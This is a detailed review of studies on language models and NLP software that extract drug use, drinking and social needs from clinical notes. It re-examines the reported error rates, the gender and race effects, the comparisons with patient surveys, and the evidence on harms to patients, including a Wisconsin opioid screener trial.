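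Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate further, to 34%. Sakib and colleagues compare this with 66% for the model without examples, but the step-by-step prompt built on the prompt with examples, and the examples alone lowered the rate to 48%. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap most for drinking, though a 29-point gap remained between notes with and without smoking.

Of the other two models, Med42, a version of Llama adapted for medicine, had the widest gap of all, so medical training did not remove the problem. Alibaba's Qwen-72B made so many errors on every kind of note that drinking added relatively few. Its false positive rate was 53% with or without smoking. Sakib and colleagues write that the alcohol and smoking shortcuts persist across all these models, but their own figures for Qwen-72B do not support this for smoking.

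More seriously, the paper reports only false positives, so a model that never reported drug use would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues found that stricter prompts can cause more misses, so the warning and the reasoning prompt may have made Llama-70B miss more real drug use. An addiction service would need to know whether they did before adopting either.

Step-by-step reasoning has also failed badly on a related task. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama-8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Asking it to reason first corrected 36% of its wrong answers but made 47.5% of its right answers wrong. The scoring counted replies in the wrong format as errors, which may explain some of the new errors. The small model may also be worse at reasoning than the 70-billion-parameter version.

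More examples do not always improve extraction. In a trial by Dogan and colleagues on 30 SHAC notes, the F1 score rose from 0.79 with no examples to 0.88 with 50, then fell to 0.76 with 100. They also found that Llama-8B sometimes extracted facts from the examples instead of the patient's note. This error could add cocaine use from an example to a real patient's record.

### Errors for men and for women

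Sakib and colleagues also report that the models made more false positives for men, and conclude that the models use gender as a cue. Their percentages for the 145 notes that recorded drinking imply the following counts.

| Model | Women wrongly marked | Men wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 22 of 41 (54%) | 74 of 104 (71%) |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 15 of 41 (37%) | 55 of 104 (53%) |
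| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 9 of 41 (22%) | 38 of 104 (37%) |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 28 of 41 (68%) | 63 of 104 (61%) |

With only 41 women, the first gap, 17 points, has a margin of error of about 18 points. A simple significance test gives a p-value of 0.045, and a more conservative version gives 0.07. The gaps in the next two rows are not significant at the usual level. The three results also come from closely related models run on the same notes, so they are not independent.

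Qwen-72B is the only model in the table from outside the Llama family. It made more of these errors for women in notes that recorded drinking, and slightly more for men in notes that recorded smoking (55% against 49% for women). The figures support the claim that Llama models tended to make more of these errors for men, which is narrower than Sakib and colleagues' claim that the gender difference persists across model architectures, sizes and prompting strategies.

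The clearest gender difference is among notes that recorded no smoking, where Llama-70B with three examples wrongly marked 11 of 111 women (10%) and 26 of 94 men (28%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons in the paper. However, men's notes recorded drinking more often, and the paper doesn't adjust for this. Another part of the gender table must contain an error. For notes with both drinking and smoking, it gives Llama-70B a false positive rate of 82% for women and 85% for men, but the rate for women and men together is 73%.

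The difference in drinking matters for fairness even if the models ignore gender. Across all 367 notes, Llama-70B without examples wrongly reported drug use for 101 of 199 men (51%) and 59 of 168 women (35%), a gap too large to attribute to chance. But 52% of the men's notes recorded drinking, compared with 24% of the women's. If the men's notes had recorded drinking as rarely as the women's, the men's false-report rate would have been about 39%, which removes about three-quarters of the gap. Giving the women's notes the men's share of drinking instead removes a little under half. Much of the gap therefore comes from the alcohol shortcut, and any other group whose notes mention alcohol more often would be affected in the same way.

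The team compared notes about men with notes about women but did not change the gender in any note, so they did not test whether gender itself affects the answers. Differences could also arise because men drink more heavily or because clinicians describe men's drinking differently. To isolate gender, the team would have to rewrite the same social history with "he" and "she" and compare the answers.

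### Adding a race or gender word

In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) used demographic injection, which means adding a race or gender word to otherwise identical text to see whether the output changes. For example, they changed "Widower admits fears" to "Hispanic widower admits fears".

The researchers used artificial text partly because they could not send real notes to ChatGPT. The real notes were also poorly suited to comparing groups, since only eight of the 154 cancer patients in the main test set were Black and one was Hispanic. The team had GPT-3.5 write sentences about employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support, and had GPT-4 insert the demographic words. People then checked the sentences. The categories did not include alcohol, tobacco or drugs, so the experiment did not test the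 extraction of substance use.

The team compared ChatGPT with Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model that they had fine-tuned on labelled notes. One task was to identify any social factor, and the other was to identify only factors that could create a need for help, such as unemployment or homelessness.

| Task | Sentence pairs | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 changed its label | ChatGPT changed its label |
|---|---|---|---|
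| Any social factor | 419 | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse social factor | 253 | 9.9% | 18.2% |

Both differences between the models are statistically significant, and Guevara and colleagues take them as a sign that the fine-tuned models are less biased. This is possible, but the fine-tuned models may just be less sensitive to any change in wording, because they had learned these labels from thousands of sentences while ChatGPT had only a prompt. Inserting a neutral word such as "tall" would have been a useful control. If "tall" changed ChatGPT's labels as often as "Hispanic" did, the problem would be general instability rather than bias.

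In the first task, ChatGPT changed its label significantly more often when a female word was inserted than when a male one was. No other comparison between groups within a model was significant, although Hispanic descriptors produced the most changes in the first task and Black descriptors produced the most in the second.

A changed label also does not necessarily favour or harm anyone. Suppose that adding the word "Black" changes the housing label in 20 of 100 sentences. If the model adds the label to ten sentences and drops it from ten others, it marks as many Black patients as before, though often the wrong ones. If it drops the label from all 20, Black patients would miss offers of housing help. Both cases count as a 20% change, so the published rates do not distinguish them. The rates also do not show whether the new labels were more accurate than the old ones.

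Guevara and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned model with Z codes on real notes. Human annotators had found an adverse social factor in the notes of 48 test patients. The model identified 45 of them and Z codes identified one. The comparison favours software that reads notes, because the reference standard was the annotators' reading of the notes. Finding a patient with some problem is also easier than naming the right one, and the model's patient-level F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.71. Its accuracy on housing is especially uncertain because the main test set contained only four sentences about housing.

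### How often answers change without any edit

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and setting their randomness to zero reduces this variation without always removing it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, argue that researchers therefore need to re-run the unchanged prompt as a baseline. They cite an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their clinical decisions on re-runs of the same prompt. If 20% of decisions change after a race word is added, that could be a large effect for one model and no effect for another. Guevara and colleagues set ChatGPT's randomness to zero but do not report such a baseline.

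In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). But they ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary, so some answers may have changed even without the added phrases. Some of the phrases also contradicted the question. One version introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman. The rates listed for individual models are also inconsistent with the overall rate. They range from 16% to 59% and average 36%, but they should average 20.3% because each model contributed the same number of comparisons.

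*Trajectory-Guided Steering* has a similar weakness. The researchers described the patient as male or female in the prompt but left the discharge summary unchanged. Llama-8B changed its answer about hypertension in 53.5% of summaries and about gout in 9.7%. If a summary refers to the patient as "he", a prompt that calls the patient female contradicts it, and some of the changed answers may result from that contradiction.

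### Clues that remain when the words are gone

Deleting or swapping a demographic word tests only that word. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined how much information about race the rest of a note contains. They deleted terms such as "African-American", "Black" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes about some 58,000 Black and white patients at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict patients' self-reported race.

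The best model could tell which of two randomly chosen patients, one Black and one white, was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing. Medical clues included sickle cell disease and asthma. Words like "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, perhaps because nurses notice these signs less easily on darker skin. When the team deleted the 25 most informative words for each race from the Boston notes, the model was still right about 73% of pairs.

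Some clues concern family life. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. Software that extracts living status or family support would find less in the Black women's notes, even if their home lives were the same as the white women's.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and the paper concludes that models can detect race where human experts cannot. But the comparison was unfair, because the team had picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two on which its prediction was uncertain. The model would therefore also have scored about half. The best model was also given all the notes from a patient's stay, an average of 24 per patient in Boston.

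The team then ran a simulation to test whether hidden information about race can affect decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, randomly assigned half of them an invented condition, and, among those with the condition, "treated" white patients more often. A model trained on these decisions, using the redacted notes, learned part of the bias. A 10-point gap in treatment led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points.

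The simulation concerned treatment, but a classifier that learns "drug misuse" from diagnosis codes could go wrong in the same way if doctors diagnose one group more readily. An extractor that reads a single short social history has fewer such clues. Passing a test with injected race words does not prove that either kind of software ignores race.

Models can also infer gender from social facts. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, turned 958 French social histories into lists of facts and removed signs of gender, for instance by giving both the male and female words for "nurse". They then asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain".

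In several models, smoking or drinking made a "male" guess more likely (odds ratios from 1.02 to 3.19) but was not linked to "female" guesses. Occupation had stronger effects, and manual jobs in particular led to "male" guesses. Of nine human volunteers, five relied on stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral. Ngo and colleagues treat any departure from "uncertain" as a sign of stereotyping and do not score whether the guess was right. If more men than women in the sample smoked, guessing "male" for a smoker would be a reasonable use of statistics, since the prompt required a guess.

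The models in this study received the social facts and had to infer the patient's gender, which is the reverse of extraction. The study therefore does not show that a model is more likely to report drinking or drug use when the patient is a man. Still, its results are consistent with the false positives in SHAC. Llama models, which made more of those errors for men, also guessed "male" most confidently. Qwen models mostly answered "uncertain", and Qwen-72B showed no consistent gender gap on SHAC. Two model families are too few to establish a connection between the gender guesses and the extraction errors.

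Instructions made a large difference. When Ngo and colleagues told the models to ignore grammatical signs of gender, Llama refused to answer in about 80% of cases and Qwen always answered "uncertain". An extraction prompt that clearly allows "not stated" might also reduce guessing, although the warning that left the alcohol gap almost unchanged included a similar instruction.

### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

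The two main extraction experiments used old models. Guevara and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT from June 2023, and Sakib and colleagues tested models from 2024. Even the models in the French study date from 2024 and early 2025. No one appears to have repeated the alcohol deletion test or the demographic injection test for social information on a leading model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether those models make the same mistakes.

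*Trajectory-Guided Steering*, from October 2026, comes closest to a repeat, but its SHAC test again used Llama-8B, a 2024 model. Removing the alcohol and smoking words changed the model's answer about drug use in 31.7% of notes. The researchers then applied a correction based on the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the method compares the answer the model favours at an early layer with the one it favours at the last. If the two match and the preference is clearly stronger at the last layer, the method pushes the model further towards that answer. If the model favours "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, the method pushes it towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.

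With this correction, removing the words changed only 16.8% of answers. The correction fixed 79% of the model's errors and made 2.7% of its correct answers wrong. When the model also had to distinguish current from past drug use, the correction fixed only 28% of errors. Weak versions of the correction did more harm than good on SHAC, so a hospital would have to tune it on labelled notes first. It also requires access to the model's layers, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide.

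Dogan and colleagues tested newer models on SHAC, but not for this shortcut. About 12% of the drug details that o4-mini reported were wrong, as were 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures include mistakes about the type of drug or how the patient took it. The team could look for the shortcut by comparing the errors in notes with and without drinking, which wouldn't require running the models again.

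The best recent evidence on race and sex concerns pain treatment. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same cases with different patient identities. They stated race and sex in some versions and used only a name in others. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the differences in pain ratings were all smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

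These results make it less likely that a race word alone strongly affects newer models, but judging pain is a different task from reading a social history. The results also do not apply to the alcohol shortcut, which can affect patients of any race or sex. Older models remain relevant because hospitals often run openly available models on their own computers to protect patients' privacy. For example, the Sydney team that searched for people who inject drugs used Llama 3.3, which is closely related to the models that misclassified drinking as drug use.

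## Comparisons with what patients report

Annotators read the same notes as the software, so their labels cannot show what clinicians left out. Experiments that edit notes have the same limit. To find these omissions, researchers need another source, usually the patients.

Patients' answers make a good reference standard only if the questions cover the same subject and period as the extracted field, patients answer truthfully, and researchers match each answer to the right record.

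### The Florida survey

In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SODA at the University of Florida's health system, where it had scored about 0.9 on labelled notes. They paid 1,001 adults $25 each to complete a confidential survey outside any clinic visit. Of these, 414 also had clinical notes and answers to the social questions built into Epic, the hospital's record software. The team ran SODA on a year of each patient's notes and counted a problem as present if any note mentioned it, excluding denials and past problems.

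The table covers six of the nine topics. The last column shows how many patients would be in both groups if SODA had flagged the same number at random.

| Topic | Reported on survey | Flagged by SODA | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 15 | 44 | 0 | 2 |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lack of transport | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abuse by a partner | 18 | 49 | 1 | 2 |
| Alcohol | 60 | 199 | 33 | 29 |
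| Trouble affording basics | 177 | 58 | 29 | 25 |

SODA flagged 44 people for drug use but none of the 15 who reported it, so its flags had no visible connection with people's answers. With only 15 people, its true sensitivity could still be as high as about 20%. Random flags would also have missed all 15 nearly one time in five, so the result does not show that SODA did worse than guessing.

SODA flagged no patients for housing or transport. Yet in the earlier cancer study at the same institution, it had found a statement about living conditions for about half of the patients. The problem may therefore lie partly in the step that converts such statements into "unstable housing".

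For alcohol, SODA flagged 55% of the people who reported a problem and 47% of those who did not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to mismatched definitions, because notes mention all kinds of drinking while the survey measured risky drinking. However, their methods section describes the survey measure as "any regular drinking". A mismatch would explain why SODA flagged 166 people who did not report a problem, but not why it missed 27 who did, because software that picks up any drinking should detect risky drinkers more easily than moderate ones.

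### Sixty missed cases

To find out why SODA missed so many people, the team reviewed 60 cases, ten from each of six topics. They compared SODA's output with a keyword search of a linked note and sorted the cases into categories with AI assistance. Only four (7%) were clear extraction failures, in which the note mentioned the problem but SODA did not capture it.

Another 21 cases (35%) formed a mixed group. In some, the note recorded "Drug use: No" for a patient who reported drug use on the survey. In others, the record and the survey measured different things, such as days of exercise per week and exercise compared with other people. In the rest, the notes were too short to judge.

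These counts are hard to reconcile. Subtracting the groups of 4 and 21 from the 60 cases leaves 35, more than half of the total, but the article describes the remainder as "a smaller number" in which the note did not mention the problem or only hinted at it. It also says that 20 of the 60 linked notes were stubs, such as phone messages. If all 20 belong to the mixed group, only one case is left for the two explanations the article discusses at greatest length.

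The 7% also does not apply to SODA's misses in general. The review took ten cases from each topic, although SODA missed 148 people with money problems and only 15 who used drugs. The reviewers also could not have recognised every extraction failure, because SODA processed all of a patient's notes and they often saw only a small part of them.

### Two surveys that agreed no better than chance

Wang and colleagues also compared the research survey with the Epic questionnaire. They report low agreement between the two and conclude that neither is a definitive measure of patients' circumstances.

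| Topic | Research survey | Epic questionnaire | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 87 | 269 | 58 | 57 |
| Trouble affording basics | 177 | 249 | 100 | 106 |
| Low physical activity | 76 | 107 | 19 | 20 |
| Few social ties | 63 | 73 | 11 | 11 |
| Alcohol | 60 | 65 | 11 | 9 |
| Lack of transport | 53 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 29 | 3 | 2 |
| Abuse by a partner | 18 | 34 | 1 | 1 |

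Across the eight topics, both surveys recorded a positive answer in 206 cases, and pairing patients at random would give about 210. Fear of disclosure could explain some disagreement about abuse or alcohol, but few people have a reason to hide their education from only one survey. On education, the Epic questionnaire marked as positive 67% of the people whom the research survey counted as having no degree, and 65% of everyone else. Different cut-offs cannot explain this result, because if one survey used a stricter definition, nearly everyone it counted should also have been counted by the other.

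This pattern would appear if the team had matched one survey's answers to the wrong patients. The article does not discuss that possibility, and the published totals cannot prove it. Such an error could also explain a chart that reads "Drug use: No" for a supposed drug user. Until someone rules it out, the finding of none in 15 is weak evidence about SODA, the notes and patients' honesty.

### Similar agreement in every group

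Wang and colleagues report that agreement between SODA and the research survey was broadly similar across race, sex and age groups. Of 27 comparisons (nine topics for each of three characteristics), two were statistically significant: physical activity by race and social ties by age. If no real differences existed, 27 independent tests would produce two or more significant results about 40% of the time.

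The result is not reassuring, however, because overall agreement can hide large differences in sensitivity. For example, two groups might each have 100 patients, 10 of whom use drugs. In the first group, software finds all 10 users but wrongly flags 10 other patients. In the second, it flags nobody. Agreement is 90% in both groups, but sensitivity is 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

For housing and transport, where SODA flagged nobody, agreement equals the share of patients who did not report the problem. Six of the 27 comparisons therefore measure only how common a need is in each group, not how well the software performed.

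The team had aimed for a sample that was half Black, but Black patients responded less often and more of them lacked notes or Epic answers, which left 94 Black patients (22.7% of the sample). If drug use was equally common in all groups, only three or four of the 15 people who reported it would have been Black, too few to compare sensitivity by race. Patients who distrust the hospital may also be less likely to answer its surveys, so the comparison could be missing the people with the most to hide.

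### Needs that never reach the notes

Other studies without the Florida study's problems also found that notes omit most of what patients report. *Structured and unstructured social risk factor documentation in the electronic health record* (Iott, Rivas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 597 parents and other caregivers at a children's urgent care clinic in San Francisco. Most (86%) reported at least one social problem, and 41% were worried about housing. A medical student read the notes instead of extraction software, with help from colleagues on ambiguous cases. Among those who reported a problem, only 5.5% had that problem recorded in the visit's note or as a Z code.

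Even perfect software could not have found more than that 5.5% in the same records. When the researchers also counted codes from earlier visits and mentions of past problems, 15.4% of all the families had something on record. Urgent care is an unfavourable setting, since a doctor treating a child's fever may have no reason to ask about rent. The study did not compare groups, and 82% of the caregivers were Hispanic.

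In *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, Vest, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,252 adults in primary care in Indianapolis, 602 of them Black. Patients completed a previously tested questionnaire for each of five needs, and keyword-based software searched their notes from the past year. The software found between 4% and 13% of the reported needs, depending on the topic. Of the 533 patients who reported unstable housing, it flagged about 32. It also flagged about five who had not reported it.

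Unlike in the Florida results, these flags were clearly associated with unstable housing. The software flagged 6% of people with unstable housing and under 1% of the others. A hospital could reasonably act on a flag, but it could not treat the absence of one as evidence of stable housing.

Vest and colleagues found that the average of the software's sensitivity and specificity for housing and legal problems varied by race and ethnicity, but the main article does not state which groups fared worse. When software misses 94% of people with a need, the groups' miss rates cannot differ much in relative terms. If it found 4% of needs in one group and 8% in another, the miss rates would be 96% and 92%, but the second group would be twice as likely to be offered help.

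Drug use is harder to study this way, but cannabis is an example where patients had less to fear from the law. Lapham, Matson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Medical Cannabis Use Reported on a Confidential Survey*, surveyed 1,688 primary care patients in Washington State, where cannabis has been legal since 2012. After weighting, 26.5% reported using it for medical reasons, while the records documented such use for 4.8%. Of the patients who reported medical use, 10% had it documented in their records. People checked what the software extracted from the notes, so extraction errors probably explain little of the gap.

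The rate of any cannabis use in the past year was 38.8% in the survey and 21.9% in the records. Some patients may have concealed their use from the clinic, but the questions also differed. The clinic asked about "marijuana", while the survey included lotions and products containing only cannabidiol, a compound that does not cause a high.

### When the note knows more than the questionnaire

The 2021 validation of the opioid classifier, which used the same screening programme at Rush University Medical Center as SMART-AI's audit, provides contrary evidence. Afshar and colleagues reviewed 1,091 hospital stays where the classifier's result before recalibration disagreed with the patient's answers. In 1,081 of them, the classifier had flagged opioid misuse and the patient had screened negative.

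A trained reviewer judged that misuse was at least probable in 533 cases (49%). Afshar and colleagues conclude that under-reporting was common, but the strength of the evidence varied greatly.

| Reviewer's judgement | Cases | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | 99 | The patient told a clinician about misuse, or a clinician recorded current misuse |
| Highly probable | 21 | Several weaker signs, or opioid dependence with suspected misuse |
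| Probable | 413 | One weaker sign, such as past misuse now in remission |
| No misuse | 558 | None of the above |

A patient who stopped using heroin three years ago and answered "no" to a question about the past year told the truth. Many of the 413 probable cases may be like this, since 263 of them had an earlier mention of opioid misuse in the record. Only the 120 cases in the top two rows, 11% of the total, are good candidates for concealment.

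The classifier's apparent accuracy depends on which cases count as correct. Judged against the questionnaires, about 36% of its flags were correct. Counting the 120 stronger cases as correct raises this to about 43%, and counting all 533 raises it to about 68%.

The reviewer also worked from the same records as the classifier, so both could repeat a doctor's mistake. Drug tests provide a partial check. Opiate tests were positive in 38% of the definite cases and 10% of the patients judged free of misuse, but hospital staff had given opioids to many patients in both groups, which can also cause a positive result.

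At least some patients told their doctor about drug use but denied it to the nurse who screened them. The validation paper cites earlier research in which hospital patients disclosed substance use more readily to their care team than to separate screening staff. People are therefore not always most open in a confidential survey. Some may confide in a doctor they know because they want treatment.

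### Who asks, how they ask, and what patients fear

O'Leary, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Hospitalized patients' health‐related social needs*, compared the answers that the same patients gave to different staff. Nurses at a Chicago hospital asked 413 patients about social needs on admission, and a researcher repeated the questions on the second or third day. Nurses recorded a housing need for 28 patients and the researcher for 52. Chance-corrected agreement on housing was 0.40, compared with about 0.06 between the two Florida surveys.

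The researcher also gave the patients a second questionnaire with different wording. Agreement between the two questionnaires ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, well above the agreement between nurse and researcher on identical questions. Who asked the questions, and when, apparently mattered more than the wording. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that patients may have feared bias from the people treating them, and also that nurses were busy and patients were in pain. The study cannot separate these explanations.

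Wording can still matter a great deal. In *Feasible and acceptable social drivers of health screening*, a study of liver patients, 43% screened positive for financial strain on one questionnaire and 8% on another. The second figure rose to 36% when the researchers also counted people who found it "somewhat hard" to pay for basics. Most of the gap therefore came from the cut-off and can be explained without assuming that patients hid anything.

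The effect of wording can differ by race. Russell, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Social Risks and Social Needs Concordance*, asked 6,596 US veterans both whether they had a problem and whether they had needed support with it. Among Black men, 9.9% indicated no housing problem but reported needing support with housing, compared with 3.6% of white men. The age-adjusted relative risk ratio was 2.67 (1.59 to 4.48). An audit that used only the first question as its reference standard would miss proportionately more Black men who wanted help, and would mark software wrong for identifying them.

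Russell and colleagues mention stigma, mistrust, self-reliance and different readings of the question as possible reasons, but did not test any of them. In *Stepped-Up Alcohol Screening in the Veterans Affairs System*, Kunins summarises a comparison of clinic alcohol screening with a mailed survey. The odds of conflicting results were 2.1 times as high for Black patients. The odds also varied up to 11.7-fold between regional networks, so how clinics screened probably mattered as well as patients' willingness to answer.

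Blood tests show that patients' answers can miss drinking too. In *Biomarker-Measured Unhealthy Alcohol Use in Relation to CD4 Count*, 17.7% of people starting HIV treatment had a blood marker of unhealthy drinking but screened negative on a questionnaire. The share was 23.2% in Uganda and 11.6% in South Africa.

### Choosing a reference standard

For current needs such as food, rent and transport, the patient's answer is usually the better standard, because clinicians record so few of these needs. For drug use, a "yes" from either the patient or the record deserves more weight than a "no". Patients have strong reasons to hide drug use and few to invent it, although a "yes" in a note may be outdated or copied. A note that reads "denies drugs" adds little to a negative questionnaire, since both depend on what the patient was willing to admit. In such cases, researchers need a test result or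 another independent record.

Stigma can also make fair software look unfair if it leads one group to underreport drug use more than another. For example, software might correctly flag 60 of the 100 drug users in each of two groups, and nobody else. Suppose 90 of the users in the first group admit their drug use on a questionnaire, but only 60 in the second do, and admission is unrelated to being flagged. Judged against the questionnaire, the software's sensitivity is 60% in both groups, but 10% of its flags appear wrong in the first group and 40% in the second.

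Unequal disclosure could therefore explain some of SMART-AI's apparently wrong alerts about Black patients. The 2021 chart review at Rush did not report its findings by race, but a similar review that did could test this explanation.

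## Evidence on consequences for patients

An extraction system can harm patients by giving them a false label, by recording a true fact that someone then uses against them, or by missing a need.

Only one study below provides direct evidence by following patients at a hospital that uses an extraction system. That study, a trial of an opioid screener in Wisconsin, mainly measured benefits. The other evidence is indirect because it concerns how people and software respond to similar information from other sources.

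| Harm | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false label changes how staff treat a patient | None. The Wisconsin trial did not report how many alerts were false or what followed from them | Experiments in which doctors or language models read biased notes |
| A true label counts against the patient | None | Studies of drug testing and child welfare reports at childbirth |
| A missed need leaves the patient without help | Partial. The Wisconsin trial measured referrals and readmissions | Surveys and chart reviews that show how many needs go unrecorded |

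None of these studies documents a case in which a label extracted by software harmed an individual patient. This is only weak evidence that such harm doesn't occur, because almost none of the studies looked for it.

### An opioid screener on live hospital notes

In a trial from March to October 2023, University Hospital in Madison, Wisconsin, used software to screen patients' notes for opioid misuse as staff wrote them. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint describing the trial, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. The software converts the notes into coded medical concepts, from which a neural network estimates the probability of opioid misuse, updating the estimate after every new note. If the estimate exceeds 5%, an alert recommending a consultation with the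 hospital's addiction specialists appears whenever a clinician opens the patient's chart. The screener came out of the same line of research as SMART-AI and the opioid classifier that missed more Black patients.

The team compared this period with the same months of 2021 and 2022, when doctors called the specialists on their own initiative.

| Outcome | Before | With the screener | Adjusted odds ratio |
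|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93 to 1.28) |
| Medication for opioid addiction | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69 to 1.09) |
| Readmission within 30 days, consulted patients | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.91) |
| Readmission within 30 days, all adults | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

Afshar and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the consultation rate would not fall by more than half a percentage point, or about a third of the starting rate. The rate rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and patients were no more likely to receive medication for addiction.

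The software flagged 157 hospital stays, fewer than 1% of the total, and produced 4,328 alerts, typically ten per stay. Clinicians dismissed about nine in ten alerts without giving a reason. They ordered 34 consultations through the alerts and the other 233 in the usual way.

This makes the fall in readmissions hard to attribute to the software. Afshar and colleagues estimate that 15.6 fewer consulted patients returned within 30 days than would have at the earlier rate. At that rate, the 34 patients referred through the alert would have had about five readmissions, so even if none of them had returned, most of the reduction would need another explanation. Some alerts may have prompted doctors to order a consultation in the usual way, but the consulted patients had also changed. The share with recorded alcohol misuse fell from 32.0% to 22.5%, and the share with liver disease fell by half.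 The team adjusted for overall illness, but this may not remove all of the difference.

The UW School of Medicine and Public Health announcement *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports the lower readmission rate as that of patients the software identified, but the preprint's comparison covers everyone who saw a specialist, flagged or not. The announcement also mentions savings of $108,800, which is 16 times the $6,801 that the preprint gives as the cost of avoiding one readmission. An average readmission costs about $16,300, so the screener could still have saved more than the $106,100 it cost to run for eight months, but only if it caused the fall in readmissions. Building it and training staff cost another $355,700.

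### What the trial leaves out

The preprint reports the race of patients who saw a specialist, but not of those the software flagged. Black patients made up 5.8% of hospitalized adults, 11.5% of consultations before the screener and 16.5% with it. The increase could be due to chance, since the last figure represents only 44 consultations. It could also reflect better care, if doctors had been overlooking Black patients who needed treatment. To tell whether Black patients received more false alerts, as they did in the SMART-AI audit, the team would have to report the race of the 157 flagged patients and check which of them misused opioids.

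A sample note in the preprint shows how the software can flag a patient. A man came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and a kidney disorder. His medical history, printed at the end of the note, listed a heroin overdose along with asthma, anaemia and broken fingers. The software estimated his probability of opioid misuse at 68%. The date of the overdose is hidden, so it may have been recent or many years earlier.

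The overdose may well be a reason to offer him help. But he was also in pain, and everyone who opens such a patient's chart sees an alert that he is at "High Risk for Opioid Misuse". The trial did not measure whether flagged patients received less pain relief or felt staff treated them differently. The nearest outcome it recorded was leaving hospital against medical advice, which rose from 6.7% to 9.4% of consulted patients. This difference could also be due to chance.

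### How a damaging note affects treatment

A randomized experiment from 2018 tested the effect of biased notes on 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). They read about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who came to hospital in severe pain. Half received a neutral note. The others received one with the same medical findings but with phrases adapted from real records, such as "narcotic dependent" and a remark that he was "insisting" his pain was still a ten.

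Readers of the stigmatizing note had a worse opinion of the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the other note. The residents also chose his pain treatment. Those who read the stigmatizing note chose weaker treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for the others.

Readers were randomly assigned to the notes, so the notes must have caused the difference. But the notes differed in about 20 places, and some of the additions were irrelevant details, such as the man spending time with friends outside a McDonald's. The experiment therefore does not show how much "narcotic dependent" contributed on its own. A single extracted field would probably have a weaker effect than a whole page of disparaging remarks, although it would also lack any context that might lead a doctor to question it.

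Accurate information can also lead clinics to refuse patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers posed as patients seeking a primary care doctor. Of the clinics they contacted, 40.7% would not accept a new patient who was taking opioids long term. The study did not involve software, but a field that made opioid use easier to find would help such clinics turn patients away more quickly.

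There is little evidence on how patients feel about having social information extracted from their records. Himmelstein and colleagues cite a study in which about 10% of patients who read their own records felt judged or offended. That result concerns how clinicians write, and patients might object for other reasons to software that collects scattered remarks about their housing or drug use into a field that more people can see.

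### Drug tests at childbirth

Some of the clearest evidence that a recorded history affects patients comes from maternity wards. Jarlenski, Shroff and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Race With Urine Toxicology Testing Among Pregnant Patients*, examined 37,860 deliveries in a Pennsylvania health system. Staff asked every patient about substance use. They were supposed to order a urine test if the answers suggested use, if the patient had a history of use in the past year, or if one of a few other criteria applied, such as a lack of prenatal care.

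After adjustment, staff tested 6.9% of Black patients and 4.7% of white patients with no recorded history of substance use. Among patients with a recorded history, they tested 76.4% of Black patients and 68.7% of white patients. A recorded history therefore made far more difference than race did, but Black patients were more than twice as likely to have one (21% against 9%), usually of cannabis use.

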